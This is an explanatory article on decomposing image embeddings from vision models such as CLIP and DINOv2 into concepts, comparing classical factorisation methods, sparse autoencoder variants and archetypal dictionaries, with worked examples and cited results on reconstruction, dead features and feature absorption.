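# Decomposing Image Embeddings into Concepts: Sparse Autoencoders, Archetypal Dictionaries and Word-Based Alternatives

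## What does it mean to decompose an image embedding into concepts?

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. Each list is an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a couple of thousand numbers. Training tends to place the embeddings of images with similar content close together. Image search, image classification and the visual side of multimodal chatbots use embeddings. But the individual numbers mean little to a person, who couldn't tell from a value of 0.37 in position 412 that the picture shows a rabbit.

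Decomposing an embedding into concepts means rewriting it as a weighted sum of a few directions that recur across many images. For example, one embedding might combine some "long ear", some "grass" and a little "blurred background". The set of available directions is the dictionary, each direction in it is an atom, and the list of weights for one embedding is its code. A feature is one atom of a dictionary that an algorithm fitted to data, together with its weights across images. A concept is something a person can recognise in images and name or describe. An atom may not match anything a person would recognise, so a feature has to be tested to find out whether it is also a concept.

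### What comes out of a vision model

Most of these models are Vision Transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts a vector that belongs to no patch, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. Layers of attention then mix information between all 197 vectors. Each vector has 768, 1,024 or 1,280 numbers, depending on which of the paper's three model sizes it comes from.

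At the output, each patch has its own embedding, which mostly describes that part of the image plus some context. The class-token embedding represents the whole image. Some researchers instead average the patch embeddings into a pooled embedding. Codes for patch embeddings show where in the image an atom is active, while a class-token or pooled embedding yields a single code without location information.

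An embedding's contents also depend on how the model was trained. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N combinations of image and text, then raises it for the N true pairs and lowers it for the rest. An image and its caption therefore end up close together in a shared space. CLIP can then classify a photograph by embedding the class names as text and picking the name closest to the photograph. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million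 training examples. SigLIP is a later model of the same type with a different loss.

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learns from 142 million images without captions or labels. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two copies get different crops of the same image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's class-token output. For a second loss, some patches are hidden from the student, and it is trained to match the teacher's output at those positions. Oquab and colleagues argued that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so a model that learns from text may miss fine detail. Because DINOv2 trains without text, it has no text encoder and therefore no embedding for the word "dog".

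CLIP and DINOv2 both have successors, and the contrast between the newer models is less sharp. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the image-only recipe to 7 billion parameters, fixed a fault that degraded patch embeddings over long training runs, and then added an alignment with text. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction to the image-text objective. Findings about CLIP (2021) or DINOv2 (2023) may therefore not hold for the newer models.

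### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Individual coordinates of an image embedding are often hard to interpret. The images on which a coordinate is highest sometimes have something in common, but often they don't. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines neurons that fire in response to many unrelated features as polysemantic, and Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the coordinates of a network's internal vectors as typically polysemantic.

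The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space and that an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) writes this as h ≈ zD, where h is the embedding, D is a dictionary with more directions, or atoms, than h has coordinates, and z is a code of mostly zero weights. Having more concept directions than coordinates is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data, for instance with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions. Sparse features seldom occur together, so interference between their directions causes little error. But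 five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, and each of the two coordinates combines contributions from several features.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic coordinates do not prove superposition. If a model had exactly as many features as dimensions, all perpendicular but rotated away from the coordinate axes, every coordinate would still mix several features. A dictionary method could also help in this case, by finding the rotation.

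Recent work casts some doubt on the linear hypothesis for vision models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tested whether concept directions carry over between very different kinds of image. It found that directions exist locally even in models trained on class labels, but in those models they fail to carry over, a pattern it calls fragmented linearity. CLIP-type models did better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that continuous concepts such as age, temperature and colour trace smooth shapes inside a language model instead of lying on isolated directions, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that concepts in DINOv2 are convex regions. If a concept is a curve or a region, a dictionary of directions may split it into fragments across several atoms. The hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption that makes the mathematics tractable.

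### One problem under different constraints

Put n embeddings of d numbers each into a matrix A, one embedding per row. The task is to find a matrix of codes Z (n rows, k columns) and a dictionary D (k rows, one atom in each) such that A ≈ ZD:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. Without further conditions the problem is close to empty. With k = d one can take the coordinate axes as atoms and set Z = A, which gives zero error and explains nothing. And for any solution and any invertible k × k matrix M, the pair ZM and M⁻¹D fits exactly as well, with quite different atoms. The constraints on Z and D therefore decide what kind of explanation comes out. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the concept-extraction methods of the preceding years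 all solve this one problem and differ in the constraints.

If each code must be a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, each embedding is replaced by one atom, and the best atoms are cluster centres, as in k-means clustering. ACE, from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), applied k-means to the classifier Inception-V3. ACE cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three resolutions, feeds each segment to the network, clusters the resulting vectors and discards outliers. In a test with 30 people, participants picked the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time, against 97% for hand-labelled concepts. The weakness is that each segment belongs to only one cluster, so it cannot be classed as both striped and furry.

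If the atoms must instead be perpendicular and of unit length, the solution is principal component analysis (PCA). No other linear method with the same number of atoms has a lower error. But PCA codes are dense, their weights can be negative, and PCA captures variation, so it can miss a dog's head if every image in the set has one. Fel and colleagues use "ICE" as shorthand for this constraint, but the ICE framework can also use other methods. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared clustering, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation within it. PCA preserved the classifier's predictions best and clustering worst. They recommended non-negative factorisation, which came close to PCA and produced components that people found easier to interpret.

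Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or positive. Atoms therefore cannot cancel each other out, which favours atoms that represent parts rather than wholes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses NMF to find concepts for a class. It takes the images that a classifier assigned to that class, rightly or wrongly, cuts crops from them, pools the activations of each crop and factorises the result. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the non-negative weights.

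The fourth constraint gives the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which a small network computes Z from A and each code can have at most K non-zero weights. SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce that limit.

In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues ran the three older methods on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, with ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images for each:

| Method | Constraint | Relative error (lower is better) | Share of weights equal to zero |
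|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (ICE) | perpendicular atoms | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| NMF (CRAFT, also ICE) | no negative entries | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| k-means (ACE) | one atom per embedding | 0.66 | 0.95 |

ACE, ICE and CRAFT have been superseded. They explained image classifiers one class at a time, with a few dozen atoms at most, and they do not transfer easily to present-day models. NMF requires non-negative inputs, but transformer embeddings contain negative values. The older algorithms also lack a natural way to learn from small batches of a huge dataset, whereas an SAE trains like any other neural network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on up to 250 million patch embeddings per pass through the data. On four vision models, including DINO and SigLIP, the SAEs had lower error at equal sparsity than two NMF variants that tolerate negative inputs.

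### Accuracy against brevity

Two numbers describe how well a decomposition does its job. R² is the share of variance in the embeddings that the reconstruction recovers:

R² = 1 − ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

where every row of Ā is the average embedding. A perfect reconstruction has R² = 1, and one that returns the average for every image has R² = 0. Sparsity is the number of non-zero weights in a code, and fewer means sparser. For a given dictionary the two pull against each other for a simple reason. Any code with at most five non-zero weights remains available when the limit rises to six, so the best achievable error can fall or stay put but never grow. More terms buy accuracy, and the sum gets longer and harder to read.

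A small example has a two-coordinate embedding, (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two atoms rebuild the embedding exactly with weights 1.2 and 1.6, and the third rebuilds it exactly on its own with weight 2. Mixtures also work, because the weights 1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t and t give the same vector for any t between 0 and 2. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so we need another criterion to choose between them. If we prefer few non-zero weights, we choose the third atom alone.

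If we delete the third atom and allow only one non-zero weight, the best code gives (0, 1) a weight of 1.6. This leaves an error of (1.2, 0), which has 36% of the embedding's squared length. Allowing a second non-zero weight removes the error. The three-atom version also shows how a coordinate becomes polysemantic, since the first coordinate is 1.2 both for an image that uses the first atom with weight 1.2 and for one that uses the third with weight 2.

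Suppose a dictionary has atoms for stripes, fur and tigers, and an image's embedding can be written exactly as either "stripes and fur" or "tiger". The second description is sparser because it uses one atom instead of two, but a single embedding can't show whether the model organises its embeddings that way. Sparsity and R² also depend on the size of the dictionary. With one atom for every image in the dataset, each code needs only one weight and R² is 1, but the dictionary is a copy of the data, so these scores mean little without the number of atoms.

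Even a large amount of data does not always resolve such ambiguities. Squires and Ravikumar give an example in which a network produces two outputs, u and v, equally often. Each output may have its own cause. Alternatively, a common cause, present three quarters of the time, may produce u in two thirds of cases and v in one third, while a rarer cause always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but when v occurs, its cause is certain under the first explanation, while the two causes are equally likely under the second. Similarly, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a sparse and accurate reconstruction is not theoretically guaranteed to have atoms that humans can interpret.

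### What a concept decomposition adds to a heat map

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which scores each pixel or region by its importance for the prediction. A heat map locates the evidence without identifying it, so the same highlighted region can fit many explanations. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". The heat map highlights regions of the picture but does not explain the mistake. CRAFT's two most influential atoms for the same prediction were interpreted by the researchers as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear while clearing snow.

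Because atoms recur across images, people can check claims based on such a reading. When ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. People still label the atoms by looking at example crops, and an atom with a sensible label may have little effect on the classifier's decision. A code describes only what an embedding contains, so ACE and CRAFT both estimate how much each atom affects the prediction in a separate second step.

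### Dictionaries from data and dictionaries from words

All the methods so far use a learned dictionary, whose atoms are fitted to embeddings and have no names until somebody inspects the images on which they are active. Archetypal SAEs also learn their atoms, but require them to be weighted averages of real embeddings, or nearly so. The alternative is a word dictionary, which is made by choosing a vocabulary beforehand and embedding each word with the text encoder of a CLIP-type model. These text embeddings are the atoms, so D is fixed and only the codes Z remain to be found.

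Every atom in a word dictionary has a name from the start, but a code can express only what the vocabulary covers, and a large weight on "rabbit" still needs to be checked against pictures of rabbits. A learned dictionary can pick up patterns that have no name, but people may be unable to interpret them. Word dictionaries also need images and text to share one embedding space. CLIP-type models provide this but DINOv2 does not, so a dictionary for DINOv2 has to be built from its image embeddings unless someone first connects them to text.

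## How does a sparse autoencoder learn features from image embeddings?

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an embedding into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an embedding. Training leaves the vision model frozen and adjusts only the encoder and decoder, so that the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals and most weights in each code are zero. The dictionary's atoms are the decoder's parameters, so training the decoder also produces the dictionary.

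### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an embedding h with d numbers and a dictionary D with k atoms, the standard SAE computes

z = σ((h − b)W + c)

ĥ = zD + b

The SAE subtracts the vector b before encoding and adds it back at the end, so the atoms don't have to represent what all embeddings have in common. Multiplying h − b by the matrix W, which has one column per atom, gives a score for each atom, and c raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount. The function σ sets most scores to zero, and the rest are the weights in the code z. The decoder multiplies each atom by its weight and adds up the results. With 768 numbers per embedding and 3,840 atoms, W and D hold about 2.9 million numbers each.

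Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z) + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalises codes with many or large weights, and L_aux is an optional term that keeps atoms in use. Atoms usually have length one, because otherwise an SAE could double every atom and halve every weight, which would lower a penalty on weight size without changing the reconstruction.

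### One training step

The vision model embeds a batch of images, the encoder computes a code for each embedding, and the decoder reconstructs the embedding from its code. The residual, r = h − ĥ, is the part of the embedding that the reconstruction missed. Gradient descent with step size η then moves atom i by 2ηzᵢr, where zᵢ is the atom's weight in the code. Atoms with larger weights therefore move further in the direction of the residual, and atoms with zero weight don't move. Gradient descent also changes the encoder's column for an active atom by 2η(r·Dᵢ)(h − b), where r·Dᵢ is the dot product of the residual and the atom.

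In the earlier example with the embedding (1.2, 1.6), two atoms and one non-zero weight, the atom (0, 1) had a weight of 1.6 and the residual was (1.2, 0). With η = 0.1, the atom moves by 0.1 × 2 × 1.6 × (1.2, 0) = (0.384, 0), and rescaling it to length one gives roughly (0.36, 0.93). The encoder does not change in this step because the residual is perpendicular to the atom. With many embeddings like this one, the atom would keep turning towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction that rebuilds them exactly.

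### Which embeddings, how many atoms

Before training, a researcher has to choose a layer of the vision model, a type of embedding, a set of images and the number of atoms. Papers differ on all four, so their results are often hard to compare.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) used CLIP's pooled embeddings, one per image, from the captioned web images of the CC3M collection. Its dictionaries had 8, 16 or 32 atoms per embedding coordinate, or 6,144 to 24,576 atoms for the larger CLIP model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used all the final-layer embeddings of ImageNet images, including both patches and the class token, with 25 atoms per coordinate. DINOv2 produces about 261 of these embeddings per image, so using patches provides far more training data from the same images.

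The training images limit which features an SAE can learn. An SAE trained only on birds has no examples from which to learn an atom for car wheels. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) trained separate patch SAEs on two bird collections, a car collection and ImageNet, using the newer models DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. A dictionary with more atoms generally allows better reconstruction, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that medium-sized dictionaries gave the most interpretable features.

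### How the variants enforce sparsity

The basic form, the ReLU SAE, sets negative scores to zero and adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the weights, to the loss. In the earlier example with the third atom (0.6, 0.8), the weights 1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t and t rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly for any t between 0 and 2. Their sum, 2.8 − 0.4t, is smallest at t = 2, where only the third atom is active, so here the penalty favors the shortest code. But it also makes the remaining weight too small, an effect called shrinkage. If only the third atom is active, with weight z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. With λ = 0.4, the weight is 1.8. Shrinkage can push a weak feature all the way to zero.

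A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the weights, and it lets the researcher choose directly how many atoms each image gets. The drawback is that a simple image, such as a bird against a blue sky, gets as many atoms as a complex one, such as a crowded market.

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. It keeps the B × K highest scores across B embeddings, so codes have K weights on average, but individual codes can have more or fewer. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues explain in *SoftSAE* (2026) that training keeps a running estimate of the cut-off score because a new image may arrive without a batch. After training, the autoencoder keeps every score above that cut-off. *SoftSAE* objects that the variation in the number of weights is largely incidental, since several high scores may reflect redundant atoms.

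JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each atom. A score above the threshold becomes the atom's weight unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. Training penalizes the number of non-zero weights. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation near the threshold.

The Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues trains on several code lengths at once. It computes the scores once, applies TopK with K set to successive powers of two up to the size of the dictionary, and adds up the reconstruction errors of all these codes. The shorter codes are contained in the longer ones. The few atoms with the highest scores must therefore give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and the rest add detail. One version weights all the errors equally and another gives more weight to those of the short codes. After training, one can apply any K or drop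 the limit and keep every positive score. (Other researchers use the name for SAEs with nested dictionaries, where the first few hundred atoms, say, must work without the rest.)

With eight atoms per coordinate, the version that favours short codes left 0.7% of the variance in ImageNet embeddings unexplained, with 83% of its weights at zero. A TopK SAE trained with K = 256 left 1.1% unexplained, and one with K = 64 left 17%. Zaigrajew and colleagues call the first result the best trade-off between accuracy and sparsity so far. But its code still has more non-zero weights than the embedding has numbers, about 1.4 for each one, because 17% of the weights are non-zero and there are eight atoms per coordinate.

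Comparisons at shorter lengths come out differently. Stępień and colleagues trained four variants on CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers, each with 4,096 atoms, and tested them on ImageNet:

| Variant | Non-zero weights, target 60 | R² | Non-zero weights, target 220 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60.0 | 0.863 | 220.0 | 0.970 |
| BatchTopK | 61.9 | 0.867 | 235.2 | 0.977 |
| Matryoshka | 66.4 | 0.850 | 238.8 | 0.960 |
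| SoftSAE | 62.6 | 0.865 | 223.5 | 0.968 |

The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest R² despite having the longest codes. The differences are small, however, and BatchTopK leads TopK partly because its codes are slightly longer.

SoftSAE, a variant proposed by Stępień and colleagues, uses a second, small network to predict a suitable K for each embedding. A hard cut after the K-th score would give that network no gradient, so for most of training SoftSAE multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to the predicted K. A penalty increases smoothly as the average predicted K approaches the budget. Towards the end of training, SoftSAE freezes the small network and switches to an ordinary TopK cut, because otherwise the SAE can store information in atoms with tiny multipliers.

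On ImageNet photographs, the predicted K was lowest for single objects on plain backgrounds, many of them birds, and highest for pictures with text or several objects. Covering parts of complex pictures with black rectangles lowered K, but blurring or filling in the background lowered it more, apparently because the rectangles' hard edges count as content. SoftSAE took about two hours to train on CLIP embeddings, compared with one and a half for the others, and the table shows no advantage in accuracy. The argument for using it is that K adapts to each image.

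### Overlapping atoms and the encoder

A simple encoder uses the transposed dictionary, so each score is the dot product of the embedding with an atom. For the embedding (1.2, 1.6) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With K = 1, the SAE keeps the third atom, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the embedding exactly. With K = 2, it also keeps the second atom with weight 1.6, and the reconstruction becomes (1.2, 3.2), with a squared error equal to 64% of the embedding's squared length. The error appears because the second and third atoms overlap and the SAE adds the shared part twice. The best possible reconstruction can't get worse as K increases, but this encoder doesn't always find it.

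This is one reason to learn W separately from D. If the encoder's columns for the first two atoms are (1, −0.75) and (−1.33, 1), both atoms score approximately zero on (1.2, 1.6), and K = 2 gives the right answer. However, this doesn't fix the third atom, which should have no weight on the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) because the other two atoms already rebuild them. Without the shift c, any column that scores zero or less on both of these embeddings also scores zero or less on every mixture of them, including (0.6, 0.8) itself. A negative shift helps only for embeddings within a certain range of lengths. More generally, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theoretical guarantee that a single pass finds the right atoms holds only if the atoms are nearly perpendicular.

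Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best code separately for every embedding. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes an SAE as an amortised version of sparse coding, meaning that one shared function replaces the separate searches. The shared function is fast but less accurate. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy on synthetic data with known codes by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and recomputing the codes one at a time. For a TopK SAE with about 3,000 atoms, this raised the correlation with the true weights from 0.86 to 0.95, and R² from 0.81 to 0.92. With about 12,000 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the SAE had not found the right dictionary. Their own method drops the encoder and optimises every code individually during training as well. It recovered both dictionary and codes almost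 perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, but it has to run an iterative search for each embedding.

The matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, lies between these two. It borrows a classical algorithm that picks atoms one after another:

1. Start with the residual r = h − b.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every atom and pick the atom with the highest value.
3. Use that value as the atom's weight and subtract the weighted atom from r.
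4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new residual, for a fixed number of rounds.

For (1.2, 1.6), the first round picks the third atom with weight 2.0, which leaves a residual of zero. A second round therefore adds nothing, and the error in the TopK example cannot occur. MP-SAE encodes with the dictionary itself, so it needs no W, which roughly halves the number of parameters.

MP-SAE picks atoms greedily, so it can still choose the wrong ones. For example, the embedding (1, 1) is exactly the sum of the first two atoms, but MP-SAE picks the third atom first because it has the highest dot product with the embedding, 1.4. It then adds the first atom with weight 0.16, leaving an error of (0, −0.12). The reconstruction is close, but the code includes the third atom instead of the second.

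*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that MP-SAE had a higher R² than other SAEs at similar sparsity on DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer trained as a classifier. MP-SAE also tolerated changes in K after training. Each extra round can only lower its error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when K changes, because its decoder has adapted to sums of the number of atoms used in training. On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the atoms picked in early rounds tended to look like whole digits and the later ones like pen strokes. Each round requires a new comparison with the dictionary, so MP-SAE needs many passes to produce a long code, while a TopK SAE needs one.

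### What each encoder assumes about the shape of a concept

The half-repaired encoder above is one case of a wider problem, which is that an encoder's design limits the concepts its atoms can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which embeddings can activate a given atom. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, these embeddings lie on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, an atom is active where its score is among the K highest, which gives regions shaped like pyramids with their tips at the origin. These regions suit concepts that differ in direction, but TopK gives every concept the same number of atoms, however much its embeddings vary.

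They tested this on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each atom by F1, which combines the share of its activations that fall in the right cluster with the share of the cluster it covers. A perfect match scores 1. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did better, since they can activate more atoms where needed.

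Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE for such data. Its encoder measures the distance from an embedding to each of a set of learned points and gives the nearby points weights that add up to one. On DINOv2 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes, with 200 atoms, SpaDE had the most class-specific features and matched some classes perfectly, including gas pump and French horn. Ten classes that never overlap are an easy case for a method based on distances, and the paper doesn't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

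SpaDE also treats concepts as points instead of directions. In a ReLU or TopK SAE, weights have no upper limit, so a concept is a direction that an image can contain to any degree. SpaDE's weights sum to one, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of the atoms and lies within their convex hull. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this the "concept as points" view, in which an embedding is close to some atoms and far from others.

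### Reconstruction compared with matrix factorisation

Despite these defects, SAEs had lower error than two NMF variants in the work on archetypal SAEs by Fel and colleagues. The comparison used DINOv2 patch embeddings of ImageNet images, with every coordinate put on the same scale. Each dictionary had 2,000 atoms, and 90% of the weights were zero, leaving about 200 nonzero weights per patch. R² was 89.5% for a TopK SAE, 89.9% for JumpReLU and 83.9% for a ReLU SAE with the L1 penalty. Semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative, reached 67.4%. Convex NMF, which also requires atoms to be built from data points, reached 55.5%.

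TopK SAEs and semi-NMF both have non-negative codes and unrestricted atoms, but semi-NMF has no encoder to limit which codes it can use. Semi-NMF can therefore match any solution a TopK SAE can reach, so in principle its best reconstruction is at least as good. The 22-point gap between them must come largely from how the researchers trained semi-NMF, using gradient descent with an L1 penalty to make the codes sparse. The result is evidence that SAEs are easier to train at this scale, but it doesn't show that factorisation describes the embeddings less well. The two NMF methods were also much more consistent across separate runs than the SAEs.

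### Dead features

A dictionary can have a high R² and still have several faults. The simplest is a dead feature, an atom whose weight is zero for every image. A researcher can interpret a working feature by looking at the images with the highest weights, which might all show striped cats, but a dead feature has no such images. Dead features stay dead because the update rule moves each atom in proportion to its weight, so an atom whose weight is always zero doesn't move.

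How common dead features are depends heavily on the vision model and the training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained TopK SAEs of the same design on many networks and found that the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Every language model in the study could have an SAE with no dead features, but for many vision models even the best settings left most features dead. High rates coincided with outliers, which are single coordinates with far more extreme values than the rest. Fel and colleagues rescaled every coordinate first and reported no dead features for their TopK SAE on DINOv2, which is consistent with outliers causing dead features but doesn't prove it. Dead features can also be rare in newer models. On ImageNet, *From Activation to Intervention* counted 55 for DINOv3 and 231 for SigLIP 2, and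 on one of the bird collections DINOv3 had none.

The usual remedy for dead features is the auxiliary term in the loss. It penalises the error that a set of inactive atoms makes when reconstructing the residual left by the active atoms, which gives the inactive atoms a gradient again. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which worked with text embeddings, this cut the share of dead features from 29% to 0.4%. Resampling is more direct. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it, the method draws a random embedding for each dead atom, computes that embedding's residual, and points the atom and its encoder column in the residual's direction. *Aligned Training* (2026) argues that such repairs add settings to tune, and instead constrains training so that features seldom die, though it shows this only for language models.

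### Feature splitting and absorption

Splitting happens when one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, separate features for spaniels, terriers and greyhounds might replace a general "dog" feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as when the narrow features together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap. A concept can also split by its aspects. In Klotz and colleagues' example of a bird's "striped belly", one feature may respond to the stripes and another to the belly region, so neither alone matches the concept.

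*Tree SAE* (2026) points out that adding atoms increases the splitting of broad features into narrower ones. Whether this is a fault depends on how the features will be used. Someone studying dog breeds may welcome the narrower features, but someone who wants to know whether a model represents dogs at all would have to find and combine them.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but stops activating on some of the images it should cover. Suppose the embedding of a frog is u, a direction for "animal", and the embedding of a dog is u + v, where v is a perpendicular direction for "mammal", and both directions have length one. With u and v as atoms, the dog's code has two weights of 1. If the atom v is replaced by (u + v)/√2, which also has length one, the dog's code needs only one weight, of about 1.41. The frog's code stays the same, and both reconstructions are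 still exact. The second dictionary gives a sparser code, so both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit favour it. But its "animal" feature is now inactive on every dog. A researcher who saw frogs, fish and birds among the feature's top images would probably label it "animal" and wrongly conclude that an image with zero weight contains no animal.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general result that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the training objective itself causes both absorption and splitting, because they turn nested categories into mutually exclusive ones, which an optimal sparse dictionary can represent stably. If so, longer training would not remove them.

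A change of encoder or loss might reduce absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested several SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts, including three parents with three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings, while MP-SAE recovered both as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. On a language model, Stępień and colleagues measured absorption rates of 0.28 for TopK, 0.27 for BatchTopK, 0.23 for SoftSAE and 0.06 for Matryoshka, at a target of 40 non-zero weights. This lower absorption is a reason to accept the Matryoshka SAE's slightly lower R². However, the evidence for trained models is narrow. The tests that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews concern the first letters of words, where the correct parent category is always clear. Absorption is harder to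 measure in photographs because it is often unclear which broader features should be active.

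## How does an archetypal dictionary tie features to real images?

The loss of an ordinary SAE depends only on how well sums of atoms rebuild the embeddings, so a single atom can point in a direction where no real embedding lies. In their 2025 work on archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues measured this for DINOv2 patch embeddings by finding the real embedding most similar to each of 2,000 atoms. For a TopK SAE, the cosine similarity averaged only 0.45. People would struggle to connect an atom this far from real embeddings to pictures, and changing an embedding along it may not affect anything the vision model computes.

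Fel and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which they did not test directly. Summed over a batch, the update rule for atoms moves the dictionary in the direction ZᵀA − ZᵀZD. The first term is a weighted sum of embeddings and pulls the atoms towards the data. The second depends on the current atoms, and therefore on the random values training started from. If the second dominates, atoms can drift away from the data.

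Their remedy is to allow only atoms that are weighted averages of real embeddings. The idea comes from a statistical method of the 1990s.

### Archetypes and cluster centres

Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, looked for a few "pure types", or archetypes, in a dataset such that every data point is a mixture of them. One of their datasets had six head measurements from each of 200 soldiers, which the Swiss army needed to design face masks. PCA gave patterns that no head could have, some with a negative distance between two points on the face. Cutler and Breiman therefore required each data point to be approximated by a weighted average of archetypes, and each archetype to be a weighted average of data points.

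With the data points as the rows of A, the archetypes are the rows of D = WA, and the problem is

minimise ‖A − ZWA‖² over Z and W

where no entry of Z or W is negative and every row of both matrices sums to one. (W holds averaging weights here. It is not the encoder matrix of an ordinary SAE.) The algorithm alternates between the two matrices:

1. Pick k data points at random as the first archetypes.
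2. Keep the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the weighted average of archetypes that comes closest to it.
3. Keep those weights fixed. Go through the archetypes one at a time and replace each with the weighted average of data points that gives the lowest total error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

The error can't rise in any step, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. Cutler and Breiman ran it from 500 random starts on the soldiers' heads. It always found the best known solution with two archetypes, but missed it in 27% of runs with three and 73% with five. More recent versions have the same weakness. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026) starts from one observation in each of several predefined groups instead of random points, but still isn't guaranteed to reach the global minimum. There is also no agreed way to choose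 the number of archetypes, although *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data* (Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup, 2026) proposes choosing the number that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

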